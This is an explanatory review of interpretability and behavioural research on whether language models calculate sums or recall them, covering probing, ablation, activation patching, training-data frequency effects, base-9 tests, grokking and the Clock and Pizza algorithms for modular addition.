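# Do Language Models Compute Arithmetic or Look It Up? The Evidence from Inside the Models

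## What it means to compute a sum or look it up, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs the rules of arithmetic into these models, but they can still add. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, a thousand additions of three-digit numbers that required no carrying, and it answered every one correctly. A correct answer doesn't show how the network got it. A machine could produce 95 as the answer to 36+59 in at least three ways.

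A language model may store "36+59" together with its answer, "95", perhaps because the sum occurred in its training text. A set of such entries is a lookup table, and a model that uses one answers by finding the matching entry, without working out the sum.

A model may instead hold partial rules, none of which determines the answer alone. One rule favours numbers ending in 5 when one operand (a number being added) ends in 6 and the other in 9. Another favours numbers from 90 to 99 when the operands are about the right size to give a sum in that range. Only 95 fits both rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls such a collection a "bag of heuristics". The rules have no order, and each adds support independently.

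The machine may instead carry out a procedure, a series of steps that works for every pair of numbers and in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. To add 36 and 59 the way schools teach it, for example, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Philosophers can dispute which of these counts as computation, but the working definitions only need to be distinct enough for experiments to tell them apart.

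The question matters beyond arithmetic because it bears on the retrieval explanation of language models, which holds that they succeed by recalling their training data and that there is no need to suppose any richer ability. This view is hard to test on essays or legal advice, because there is no single right output and no way to list the possible inputs. Arithmetic is easier to test because anyone can work out the correct answer to a sum, and all the sums within a given range can be listed. As Nikankin and colleagues point out, a model could do arithmetic by memorisation or with an algorithm, so correct answers to short sums do not show which one it uses.

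### How big the table would have to be

A full table for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries. A table for adding single digits needs only 200, because each of the 10 × 10 digit pairs needs one entry without an incoming carry and one with it. Adding 36 and 59 with the small table takes two lookups. First, 6 and 9 without a carry give 5 and a new carry, then 3 and 5 with that carry give 9. The same 200 entries work for numbers of any length, but only with a procedure that lines up the digits, works from right to left and passes the carry along.

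The full table soon becomes impossible as numbers get longer, since two ten-digit operands would need about 10²⁰ entries. But the table for three-digit operands has only a million entries, and Llama 3 8B has eight billion parameters, or thousands per entry, so memorisation can't be ruled out for lack of space. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour and what happens inside it, about which the three hypotheses make different predictions.

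| | Full table | Partial rules | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums absent from training | A guess | Right where enough good rules overlap | Right, in principle for longer numbers too |
| Errors | No arithmetical pattern | Partly right, such as a correct last digit with the wrong ten | Traceable to a faulty step, such as a dropped carry |
| Intermediate results | None | Many partial properties, side by side | Quantities that later steps use, such as the carry |
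| Damage to one part | Particular sums disappear | Every sum under the rule gets somewhat weaker | Every sum that needs the step fails |

Real evidence rarely separates computation from lookup so clearly. A model that answers 85 to 36+59 may have dropped a carry, or it may have a good rule for last digits and a poor one for size. A network can also spread a memorised table over shared weights, so that damage makes many answers less accurate without deleting any. The row on intermediate results is more useful, because researchers can inspect the layers directly. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) reason that if a model retrieved and recombined what it had learned, certain layers would map the question straight to the answer. A model that calculates should approach the answer in stages.

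### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule for a layer, which is plain addition:

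vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total of vectors. Each component reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components.

Attention heads move information from one position to another. In "36+59=", the model produces the answer at the equals sign, so attention heads must bring information about the 36 and the 59 there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons fires for some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the stream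 is a sum, researchers can calculate how much a single neuron added to the logit of "95". They can also apply the final scoring step to the stream partway through the layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which answer has the highest score at that depth.

How a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task it has to solve. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, early Llama models and the Qwen models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. In the second group, "347" is one symbol that does not show its digits. As Baeumel and colleagues explain, these models also have to produce an answer such as "578" in a single pass through their layers. A single-digit model such as Google's Gemma 2 only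 has to produce the "5" and can leave the rest to later passes. But it writes the leading digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from digits it has not yet written. In 36+59, the leading digit is 9 rather than 8 because 6+9 carries a 1.

How a tokeniser splits numbers also affects accuracy. Some tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and a group's place value depends on the number's length. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, inserted commas to force grouping from the right (1, 234, 567) in a model behind OpenAI's chat interface. With eight worked examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Findings about the mechanism in one model may therefore not carry over to models that split numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues give this caveat about their own work, because the algorithms people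 use depend on splitting numbers into digits, and the models they studied do not do this.

### Why an MLP neuron resembles a lookup

Much of the dispute over arithmetic turns on a way of describing MLP layers that comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, they write the layer's output as

f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

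with one term per neuron. Here x is the incoming vector, k₁ holds the first neuron's input weights, v₁ holds its output weights, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The product x·k₁ is large when the input resembles the pattern in k₁. So k₁ works as a key, and v₁ is the value stored under it.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron, for example, fired for passages ending in a time range. Nikankin and colleagues describe an arithmetic counterpart in Llama 3 8B, a neuron that fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that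 range. Given 226−68, it raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of about thirty wrong answers.

The key-value formula fits any MLP of this design, whatever the network does with it, so a transformer that carried out school addition without a mistake would have keys and values too. "Lookup" is a natural word at this level and remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula and offers "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer. But an input matches each key only to some degree, and many neurons respond at once. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron in at least about 68% of cases, so neurons that store pairs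 of patterns and outputs can together produce an output that none of them stores.

### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network uses its parts by reading, removing or swapping its activations. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that are enough to produce most of its behaviour on a task.

Researchers read a model's internal activations with a probe, a simple model trained to recover some quantity from them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to the small model Gemma 2 2B and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign. In the late layers, their probes recovered the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy. The model had answered about half of these sums wrongly, so the probes must have been right on at least roughly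 four in five of those. A probe can thus show that information is present in the activations, in this case the correct first digit, even when the model answers wrongly.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the activations contain 327 and 471, a flexible probe might learn to add them itself. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that their probes could read the digits of the operands at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, but could read the sum only in much deeper layers. The probes are therefore unlikely to have done all the adding, but the researchers do not claim that the activations hold a clean copy of the answer. They think it more plausible that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports a general concern that a complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

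One safeguard is to restrict the probe's form. The probes in Levy and Geva (2024), *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, read each digit as an angle on a circle, so 7 is seven tenths of the way round. In the best layer of the open model Mistral 7B, they recovered every number in the validation set. In Llama 3 8B, they also recovered up to 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" written as words, though they had not been trained on number words.

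Ablation can test whether a model uses a component or signal, which a probe cannot. The researcher sets a component's contribution to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how the model's answers change. Zhou and colleagues did this with GPT-2-XL, an older model that they had trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. They filtered out parts of the signal that represents numbers. The slowly varying part of this signal indicates roughly how large a number is. The fast part repeats every few numbers, for example every 2, 5 or 10, which helps to fix the last digit. Removing the slow part from the MLP layers cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 with the last digit still right. Removing the fast part from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. The two removals caused different kinds of error, which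 is much better evidence of separate roles than a drop in accuracy alone.

Even so, ablation shows that the intact model relies on a part without showing how the part works. Zeroing an activation can also push the network into a state that never arises in normal use. Some of the damage is then an artefact, and the part looks more important than it is. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because other components may compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components that become active when the usual ones fail; in one study these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each ablation with the removal of randomly chosen components of the same size. They also recommend neutralising everything outside the proposed circuit and measuring how much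 of the behaviour survives.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and then runs the model on a second prompt with the saved activation in place of its own. In an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the model is given 347+231, which makes 578, but the activations of a group of neurons linked to the units digit are replaced with those from 261+512, which makes 773. The output becomes 573, with the units digit of the second sum and the hundreds and tens digits of the first. Across 200 pairs of additions without carrying, the swap produced exactly the intended mixture in 51% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 24% in the larger Llama 3 70B. The neurons clearly influence the units digit, but often not enough to determine it.

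The choice of prompts determines what researchers can learn from a patch. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) compares ordinary pairs of sums with pairs that share a result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Swapping a component that carries operands should affect the model's prediction in both cases. Swapping one that carries only the result should have little effect when both sums equal 32.

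The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from a correct run into a wrong one tests whether a part is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the part is necessary. Suppose a model needs both a last-digit signal and a size signal to produce 95. Corrupting either signal loses the answer, but restoring one while the other is still wrong does not bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda add that every patching result holds only for the range of prompts tested, which in arithmetic are often short sums without carries.

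Researchers usually patch one component at a time and then assemble the effects into a circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this step assumes each component's effect stays the same when other components change. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, single patches generally cannot show whether it would still add 0.5 once an earlier head had changed. The difference can be small, but researchers have to test the combinations that single patches leave out to find out. When Kadu and colleagues did this on a well-studied language circuit in GPT-2 small, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. *Position* (2026) lists further assumptions behind patching claims, including that the chosen components cover all the causal pathways and that the swap does not activate a dormant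 one.

More than one explanation can pass such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which amounts to adding two binary digits and dropping the carry. The network was small enough to test every subnetwork. Many different subnetworks reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single subnetwork could be interpreted in several ways. They also tried two candidate algorithms, and both passed the swapping test perfectly. In a model with billions of parameters, a successful patch rules out explanations that predicted a different output, but several others may still fit the result.

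## 2020 to 2023: what could be inferred from answers alone

Before researchers looked inside large models to see how they do arithmetic, they had to judge from the models' answers, which they sometimes compared with the training text. The studies from 2020 to 2023 tested models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are out of date, but researchers still draw the same kinds of inference. A 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, summarizes research on arithmetic errors, especially in multiplication, as evidence that models rely on superficial pattern-matching rather than algorithms.

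### Searching GPT-3's training data

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested it on 2,000 random problems for each type of arithmetic problem, with solved examples in the prompt. It got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions.

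"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its three-digit addition and subtraction test problems by searching the training data for them in two written forms, like "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so at most about 1% of those answers could have come from the matches.

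Brown and colleagues described this as a spot check. It would miss a sum set out in a column, a sum with the operands swapped, or a subtraction such as 690−231 that contains the same fact as 231+459. A looser search might have found more matches, but it would have needed to find far more for lookup to explain the model's accuracy. If the test problems were typical, the two forms searched for supplied only about 8,500 of the million entries in a full three-digit table.

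The five-digit results are better evidence against a table than the search is. GPT-3 got 9 to 10% of the five-digit problems right. There are more than eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that answered only from stored sums would need more than 700 million of them to reach that score, and it seems unlikely that any text would contain so many. Brown and colleagues thought these results showed at least some capacity to generalise to longer numbers, though partial rules would also explain them.

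The scores also fall too fast for a column-by-column procedure with a steady error rate. If every column had the same chance of being right, 80.2% on three digits would imply about 75% on four, but GPT-3 scored 25 to 26%. Tokenisation may be part of the reason. The 2023 survey *Language Model Behavior* notes that a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers in unpredictable ways, which would make it hard for any procedure to line up the digits.

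Brown and colleagues also examined GPT-3's wrong answers. The model often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than using a memorised table. These errors are evidence against a table whose entries are either correct or missing. But partial rules can produce the same errors, and so could a lookup that sometimes returns the entry for a similar sum. Such a lookup might answer 36+59 with 85, the same result as failing to carry the 1, because 85 is the correct answer to 36+49.

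*Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) came to the opposite conclusion about the same model. GPT-3 correctly gave 99999999 as the sum of 12345678 and 87654321. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, it gave the same answer, though the correct sum is 21111110. They guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate and was remembering sums that appear often on the internet, including sums of numbers up to 1,000.

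The guess that GPT-3 recalled its answers is convincing for the eight-digit sum, because it repeated a well-known answer where it did not fit. For smaller sums, the guess conflicts with the search by Brown and colleagues, which found fewer than 1% of the three-digit problems. GPT-3 may well have recalled the eight-digit sum and produced the others another way.

### Common and rare numbers

A search for exact sums could miss subtler effects of the training text. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked whether models do better with numbers that are common in that text. They could test this because the research group EleutherAI had released both its models and their training data, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile.

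They counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. Then they gave GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, 5,000 additions and 5,000 multiplications. The first operand was a common number below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. They ranked the operands by frequency and calculated

performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

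With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2% of the additions right, and the gap was 16.8 percentage points. It got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared on the order of millions of times, so none was really rare.

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model with proper arithmetic skills should do about equally well with 23 and 24, however often each occurs in its training text. They suggest that having no gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers may be necessary, but not sufficient, for claiming that a model reasons. In reply to the GPT-3 check, they argue that even if exact sums are rare in the training data, much simpler statistics, such as how often a single number occurs, could still influence the model's answers.

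A gap in accuracy between sums with common numbers and sums with rare ones could appear whether the model looks up answers or calculates them. If the model used a table, we would expect a gap because sums with common numbers would appear more often in training and be stored more reliably. But counts of individual numbers include much more than sums. Most texts that contain 24 use it in a date, a price or a page number. These uses don't give the answer to 24+18, but they can help the model form a precise internal representation of 24. If the model adds by combining representations of the operands, a poor representation of 23 will cause errors in many sums that include 23, even when the procedure is general.

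Counts of number pairs come closer to testing whether a model remembers particular sums. With 16 solved examples, the accuracy gap in addition was 16.4 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first operand appeared, 27.3 when they ranked them by how often the two operands appeared near each other, and 31.0 when they used the first operand and the answer. Stored sums could explain some of this increase, but so could differences in difficulty. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to add; adding 10, for example, never causes a carry from the units. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that confounders may remain. They recommend interventions during training, which would let researchers change how often a number appears and see whether accuracy changes too.

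Razeghi and colleagues also tested GPT-J on converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With eight examples, the model got 99.6% of these conversions right, with no gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. When it converted years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, it got 45.4% right and the gap was 55 points. Razeghi and colleagues think the model could generalise in the easy case, although they allow that they may have measured the wrong frequencies. If they are right, GPT-J had a rule for converting decades that worked across the numbers tested, while its ability to convert years to months depended heavily on which numbers it was given.

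### Adding in base 9

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 36 and 47, we add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 3, 4 and 1 make 8, and the answer is 84. In base 10 the same digits give 83. The method is the same in both bases, but base 9 is much less common in text.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this difference to test whether models had a general method or one tied to base 10. They gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. Outside base 10, they kept only problems for which the base-10 answer would be wrong. To check that the models could count in each base, they also asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

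| Model | Base 10 | Base 9 | Base 9, told to reason step by step | Next number in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 9.8 | 77.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-2 | 98.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 |

Half of the next-number questions used numbers ending in 0, where adding one gives the same result in both bases. A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would therefore score 50%, close to what Claude and PaLM-2 scored. Their near-zero scores on addition may only show that they kept using base 10. GPT-4 clearly responded to the instruction, so its drop from 100% to 23.4% is more informative.

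The problem set excluded sums whose answers have the same digits in base 9 and base 10, which are those where no column reaches nine. Every base-9 problem therefore involved a carry, which made base 9 harder in one respect. But GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right, with and without carries, so carrying alone cannot explain the difference.

Familiarity with the base explains the scores better than closeness to ten, which would make bases 9 and 11 the easier ones. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both common in computing, but only 38.4% in base 11. Wu and colleagues call this a memorisation-like effect and conclude that the models rely at least partly on procedures that do not transfer.

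The base-9 result shows that GPT-4's addition depended on a familiar format, but not that GPT-4 had stored the answers to whole sums. A network could follow a procedure, lining up digits and passing carries correctly, and still fail in base 9 because the single-digit sums it relies on are decimal. People who add by the school method also rely on remembered sums, such as 6+7=13, which is written 6+7=14 in base 9. A network that represented numbers by their position in a cycle of ten would fail in the same way. GPT-4 could still easily have stored the answers for two-digit numbers, since there are only 8,100 pairs.

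Wu and colleagues also found evidence that GPT-4 was using a transferable method. When they put worked examples in the prompt and had GPT-4 write out its steps, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% with no examples to 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen. Sixteen examples could not have supplied the answers to the thousand other sums in the test. However, because GPT-4 was writing down intermediate results, the improvement shows only that it could follow a procedure in text. It doesn't show what the model's layers do when it has to give the answer at once.

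Wu and colleagues' argument from longer numbers is weaker. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% on two digits to 83.4% on four digits in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation, because extra digits should not matter much if the answers are stored. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy would also decline more slowly with a well-practised procedure than with a poorly practised one, because each extra column adds less risk of a mistake.

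### Why several mechanisms remained possible

Correct answers to short sums are consistent with every mechanism, so a researcher who sees only answers has to try unfamiliar problems or look for errors. Interpreting either kind of evidence requires a further assumption about the mechanism. Failure on longer numbers is evidence against a procedure only if the procedure should extend to them, and it may not, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its tokeniser may split long numbers differently. Failure in another base is evidence against a procedure only if no part of the procedure is specific to decimal. A missed carry suggests that the model uses the column addition taught in school only if no other mechanism would produce the same wrong digit.

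A model may also use different mechanisms for different sums, which an average accuracy hides. GPT-3's answers to the eight-digit problems look like recall, but recall cannot plausibly explain all of its five-digit successes. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. The behavioural evidence was enough to reject the idea that models only repeat sums they had seen verbatim. Partial rules, a procedure built on small decimal tables, and direct operations on representations of numbers all remained possible.

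Higher accuracy would not have shown whether models compute arithmetic or look it up. Models have become more accurate since 2023, though the 2025 generation still made mistakes without tools. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions right to 15 significant digits with minimal reasoning, and 98.4% with maximal reasoning. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini could run code. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that by October 2026 commercial models had improved at arithmetic and often used tools for larger calculations, but could still get sums wrong.

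## 2022 to 2025: small networks that memorise first and then learn an algorithm

Researchers could not tell from answers alone how large models add, so some turned to networks small enough to study in detail from the inside. Much of this work uses modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock times work this way with a modulus of 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The full addition table for a modulus of 97 has only 9,409 entries, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

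### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on parts of such tables. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no digits and no sign that 5 comes after 4. They compare the task to filling in a Sudoku.

In one run, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training examples right in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. For most of the run, the network behaved like a lookup table. Power and colleagues called the late improvement grokking.

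Grokking does not always happen. With more training data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose together. For one complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. In a task that involved combining permutations, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other training methods tested.

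### The Clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks does once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon fitted the training sums, and after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) it reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

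The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. With a modulus of 5, each step round the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same direction as 144 degrees because a full turn is 360. That is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

The network works with vectors, so it represents a number a by two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

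cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the example 3+4 modulo 5, 3 has coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 has coordinates (0.31, −0.95). Combining them with the trigonometric identities gives (−0.81, 0.59), the coordinates of 2. The network's attention and MLP layers perform this calculation.

The last step gives every possible answer c a score:

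cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the right answer. In the small example, the right answer, 2, scores 1. The numbers 1 and 3 each score 0.31, and 0 and 4 each score −0.81. With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so a slight error could change the result. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle puts different numbers next to each other, and only the right answer scores highest on all five.

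Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along these directions. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose significantly when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, whereas it should have risen if the network still depended on stored sums.

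By the working definitions at the start, this is a general procedure, because the network produces the coordinates of the sum and a later step uses them. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, object to calling it an algorithm because, in their view, the network only approximates the equations with values fixed in its weights and could not switch to another modulus as a symbolic program could. They are right that the procedure is narrow, but it gives correct answers for the 70% of sums the network never saw, which a table of training examples could not do.

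### How the table gives way

Nanda and colleagues applied two measures throughout the training run to find out when the algorithm appeared. For the first, they removed the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. This should disable the Clock but not a memorised table, which would be spread over many frequencies. For the second, they kept only those frequencies to see how well the Clock worked on its own. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

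| Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on new sums | Training loss without the five frequencies | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | Falls | – |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Low | High | Rises | Falls |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Falls sharply |

Over 8,000 epochs, the network changed how it answered the training sums, though its accuracy hardly changed. At first it could answer them without the five frequencies, but by the end of that period it relied on them. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the table.

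The evidence for the table is less direct than for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues inferred memorisation from the gap in performance between seen and unseen sums, and because removing the key frequencies did little damage early in training. They did not locate individual table entries. They also needed the finished algorithm to know which frequencies to track. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished algorithm and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

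Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that a network gives up a table that already answers every training sum because weight decay favours a more efficient solution. On their account, the general solution is slower to learn but produces larger logits from weights of the same total size. A table needs more weight for each extra sum it stores, while the algorithm needs the same amount however many sums there are. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical size of training set. Varma and colleagues tested four predictions from this theory and confirmed them all. They also produced "ungrokking", in which a network with perfect accuracy on new examples falls back to low accuracy, so a network can also go from an algorithm back to a table.

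It is less clear whether weight decay is necessary. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay, but the noise from updating the weights on random batches of examples may have been a substitute, since they found that such noise helps networks generalise.

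### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock is not the only algorithm that solves modular addition. It has to multiply the coordinates of one operand by those of the other, and attention can do this because it scales the information from each token by a weight that depends on other tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give every token the same weight, so that it could only add the operands' vectors together. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles.

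The network with fixed attention finds the midpoint between the two operands, inside the circle. With a modulus of 5, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies at 252 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, which is equivalent to 144 degrees, the position of 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 72 degrees, which doubles to 144 as well. The two midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on that line, and the lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name Pizza. To find the right slice, the network needs absolute values instead of products, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values.

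The method has trouble when the operands lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the Pizza's scores has an extra factor that shrinks to zero in such cases:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the two algorithms apart. The logit of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the operands in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. They measured how much the correct logit varied among sums with the same difference, relative to its variation over all sums. The ratio was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. They also compared how the logits responded to small changes in each operand's vector. A Pizza network adds the two vectors, so the responses should match. They were 99%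 similar with fixed attention and 33% similar with ordinary attention.

The researchers then kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong when the operands differed by certain amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was back above 90%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

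On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in this network's logits, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained 75%. Similarly, in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the Clock's terms explained 81% of the variation in artificial logits built from the Pizza formula. A formula can therefore fit a network's output quite well and still describe the wrong mechanism. The tests that worked checked for something that only one of the two algorithms would produce.

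Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some appeared to use both algorithms at once. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged their numbers in clean circles, and only about 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. The Clock and the Pizza are the best understood solutions, but many networks that solve the task may use neither.

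### Inside the Pizza's MLP

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint by running it on every possible input, which did not explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the neurons together approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction, at some angle φ, and supports answers according to twice that angle. Leaving out the Pizza's extra factor, with k standing for what was w above, the neurons' combined output approximates

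∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. A student can estimate an area by adding up thin rectangles under the curve, and each neuron contributes one such rectangle. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the true integral by only 3% to 5%. They trained 150 more networks with different random starting points. The expected match between each neuron's input and output frequencies held throughout in 100 of the 151, and for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks the error was below 10%.

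In the key-value description of MLPs, each neuron's key is a range of midpoint directions, and its value is a wave of support for some answers. The neurons' sum is accurate because their angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, but a researcher looking at only one neuron could easily take it for a rough stored rule.

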